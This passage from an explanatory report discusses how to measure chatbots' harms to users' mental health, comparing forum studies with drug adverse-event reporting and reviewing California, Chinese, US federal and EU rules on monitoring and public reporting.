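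The percentages in such a study depend mostly on which forums the researchers chose. The 176 posts were 14.85% of those in the table of themes, and 12.32% were about matters such as whether advanced AI could escape human control. These shares reflect the mix of the two communities more than they describe chatbot users. A study of r/ChatbotAddiction alone would have found a much larger share of posts about dependence, and a study of a forum for Replika enthusiasts might have found mostly affection.

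The number of forum posts is also a poor measure of how many people have a problem, because one person may write 20 times in a bad month while thousands of others with the same problem write nothing. Forum data are more informative about sudden product changes, as in Do and colleagues' study.

These sources would probably all miss Marta, who cancels on her sister to talk to a chatbot. She isn't a psychiatric patient, doesn't think the chatbot has harmed her and has no reason to join a support forum. Outside evidence is most useful for finding severe harm that someone has recognised, but emotional reliance can develop unnoticed for months.

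### What drug regulators do with incomplete reports

Drug regulators have used this kind of evidence for decades. Trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also collect spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. In the United States, companies must forward reports of serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. Regulators use the number of reports to decide what to investigate, but they don't treat it as a rate of harm, because most reactions go unreported and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction.

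One common method avoids the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. Applied to chatbots, the proportional reporting ratio would be

share of this chatbot's reports that mention delusions ÷ share of other chatbots' reports that mention delusions.

If 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention delusions (20%), compared with 40 of 800 about all the others (5%), the ratio is 4. Calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot, but publicity can distort it. If a television programme about the first chatbot prompted 40 more reports of delusions, the ratio would rise to 6.7 without any change in the chatbot.

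Spontaneous reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare. Doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects from relatively few cases because such defects hardly ever occurred without it. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common among older patients anyway, so it took a randomised trial to settle the matter in 2004. Similarly, reports could reveal that a new model was convincing people it was a trapped spirit, but researchers would need trials to find out whether it was making millions of users slightly lonelier, because so many people are lonely already.

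Drugs are also easier to monitor for two reasons. Regulators can estimate how many people take a drug from prescriptions, and a report usually names the product. Moore and colleagues couldn't identify which model nine of their 19 participants had used. They want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, with independent researchers and health authorities. This would help with both problems if the records included the model version and the number of users.

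Existing databases of AI incidents can't do this job, and counting their entries by year would measure news coverage. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records the Danish study of 38 patients as a single incident. The entry also states that chatbot use directly led to worsening illness, which the researchers explicitly did not conclude.

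### What the law requires

The rules that come closest to monitoring users' wellbeing differ in what they require and who sees the results.

| Rule | What companies must measure, report or do | Who sees the results | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Count crisis referrals and describe protocols on suicidal thoughts | The public, through a state office | July 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Assess risks to children before release; undergo audits | Mostly the company and its auditor; the public gets summaries of audits | July 2027; first audits due by 2029 |
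| China, interim measures | Detect distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use | The authorities oversee compliance | July 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children | The agency | September 2025 |
| EU, AI Act | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | August 2025 |

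The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) is the only one that requires companies to regularly publish a figure about users. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, a definition that seems broad enough to include ChatGPT. Each year, companies must report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The report may contain only this count and descriptions of the company's protocols. The law doesn't require any figure for dependence, loneliness or heavy use.

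The count is very hard to interpret because it depends on four things:

referrals = users × share who write about suicide × share of them the system detects × notices per detected user.

If a company's user numbers doubled and its system began to miss half the kind of cases it used to catch, the published count would stay the same. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but the count won't measure how well those methods work.

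An earlier version of the bill would have required more useful data. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count would have measured model behaviour. Under the final law, companies instead report how many notices they issued. Moore and colleagues doubt that these notices help everyone, since many of their participants went through repeated crises while talking to chatbots.

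California's second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Companies must assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must cite the public benchmarks they consulted and, if they relied on those alone, justify doing so. Lawmakers evidently saw that a benchmark score might not be enough, but a company could satisfy this part of the law with private tests and no evidence from real users.

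The law also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, children may spend no more than two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. Because this limit starts on a fixed date and ends at a user's eighteenth birthday, researchers could study its effects by surveying 17- and 18-year-olds before and after it starts.

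SB 1119 also creates something like spontaneous reporting. Companies that allow child users must let outsiders report incidents to them, and California's attorney general must open a complaints system by January 2028. But the law doesn't require companies to publish these reports or pass them on. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version also required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers, which the enacted text leaves out.

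China addresses dependence more directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that five agencies issued the rules in April 2026 after identifying emotional dependency as a risk of these services. The rules cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not those for work, education or customer service. The summary by Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, lists no duty to publish how many users were distressed or dependent.

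One Chinese provision could make monitoring more trustworthy, perhaps unintentionally. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the rules prohibit companies from training models on sensitive personal data from companion conversations. Measurements based on those data are therefore more likely to stay held out from training. The protection is only partial, because a company could still use the measurements to choose between models.

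The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they monitor for harm before and after release. The answers could let the FTC compare the companies' methods better than anyone else outside the companies can now, but this is a one-off inquiry and the answers go to the FTC rather than the public.

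The EU's reporting duty is continuous, but it applies to serious incidents such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a gradual loss of friendships would be unlikely to qualify. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring very large online platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' mental wellbeing and give approved researchers access to data. These requirements apply to a chatbot only if regulators treat it as a very large platform or search engine.

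### The case for regular public reports

Early in October 2025, Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that large technology companies did not carefully monitor or openly report the harmful effects of chatbots. OpenAI published its first prevalence estimates later that month. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, then argued in the New York Times that the company should publish its mental health figures on a fixed schedule, perhaps quarterly, as social media companies do in their transparency reports.

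The strongest reason for publishing on a schedule is that the company can't choose when to publish. Suppose a company measures a rate every quarter for two years, and the true rate never changes. If each measurement is equally likely to be above or below the true rate, some will almost certainly be below it. Readers who see only those will think the problem is smaller than it is. A schedule also lets outsiders follow the trend and see whether the rate jumped after a new model was released.

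Privacy is the most common objection to sharing conversations, but it is a weak objection to sharing counts, which differential privacy can protect. Privacy is a bigger concern when checking the counts, because an outside auditor would have to read at least some conversations. SB 1119 handles a similar problem by letting companies require auditors to work on company premises and by restricting what auditors copy.

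Changing definitions are a more serious problem. A company that improves its classifier may report a higher rate although its users are no worse off. Statisticians faced the same problem when the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999. They coded a large set of earlier deaths under both systems and published the ratio between the results for each cause. A developer could likewise run its old and new classifiers on the same users. If the old one flagged 0.15% of users in March and the new one flagged 0.21%, readers could multiply earlier figures by 1.4 to compare them with later ones. The ratio might drift as models and users changed, so the developer would have to recalculate it periodically.

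The hardest objection to answer is that reporting rewards companies for looking less carefully for problems. Suppose 0.10% of company A's users and 0.20% of company B's are emotionally reliant, but A's classifier finds 90% of its cases and B's finds 30%. Ignoring false alarms, A would report 0.09% and B 0.06%, so newspapers would call B safer even though its true rate is twice as high.

Legal liability can strengthen this incentive. Some duties in SB 1119, such as preserving a child's conversations after serious self-harm, apply only once a company knows what happened or has warned a parent. A company that doesn't look has less to preserve and leaves less evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer to find. Lawmakers have already dealt with one version of this problem in SB 243, which originally protected users whom a company *knew* to be children and so gave companies a reason not to find out. SB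 1119 replaced this with a duty to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

A regulator could apply the same idea to detection. An outside body could keep a secret set of labelled conversations, run every company's classifier on it, and publish the share of real cases each one found. Readers would then see that Company B's classifier found 30% of real cases, and could work out that its reported rate of 0.06% meant a true rate of about 0.20%. Companies would still know their classifiers much better than the regulator, and the outside body would have to replace the secret set regularly because the conversations people have with chatbots change.

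### When the reported number becomes a target

Companies will try to manage any number that affects their reputation, and they can push SB 243's referral count up or down. If the public sees a high count as a sign of a dangerous product, a company can raise the threshold for showing a helpline number, and some people in danger won't see one. If the public sees it as a sign of diligence, the company can show the helpline number even to users who mention death only as a figure of speech. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early on AI risks can entrench ineffective measures, and a mandatory referral count could well become such a measure.

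A published rate of emotional reliance would be a better measure, but companies would also be under pressure to lower it. One could do so by dropping a popular feature and letting attached users go elsewhere. Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, announced the suspension of AI agent features shortly before the new rules took effect. If their users moved to smaller apps, measured dependence on the large services would fall even though people were no less dependent.

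Public reporting is therefore most useful alongside a measurement that the company doesn't control. National health surveys could provide one by asking a random sample of adults how often they use chatbots, whether they find it hard to stop and how often they see friends. Researchers could then estimate the share of all adults affected, which they can't do from hospital records or donated logs alone. A survey of 10,000 people could estimate a 3% rate of problematic use to within about a third of a percentage point. It would be too small to measure a rate as low as 0.15% precisely, and it would rely on people's own accounts. But it would include people who had moved to another app, and no developer could change the result by rewording a classifier prompt. If companies' reported rates halved over two years while the survey's stayed at 3%, regulators would have good reason to inspect the classifiers.
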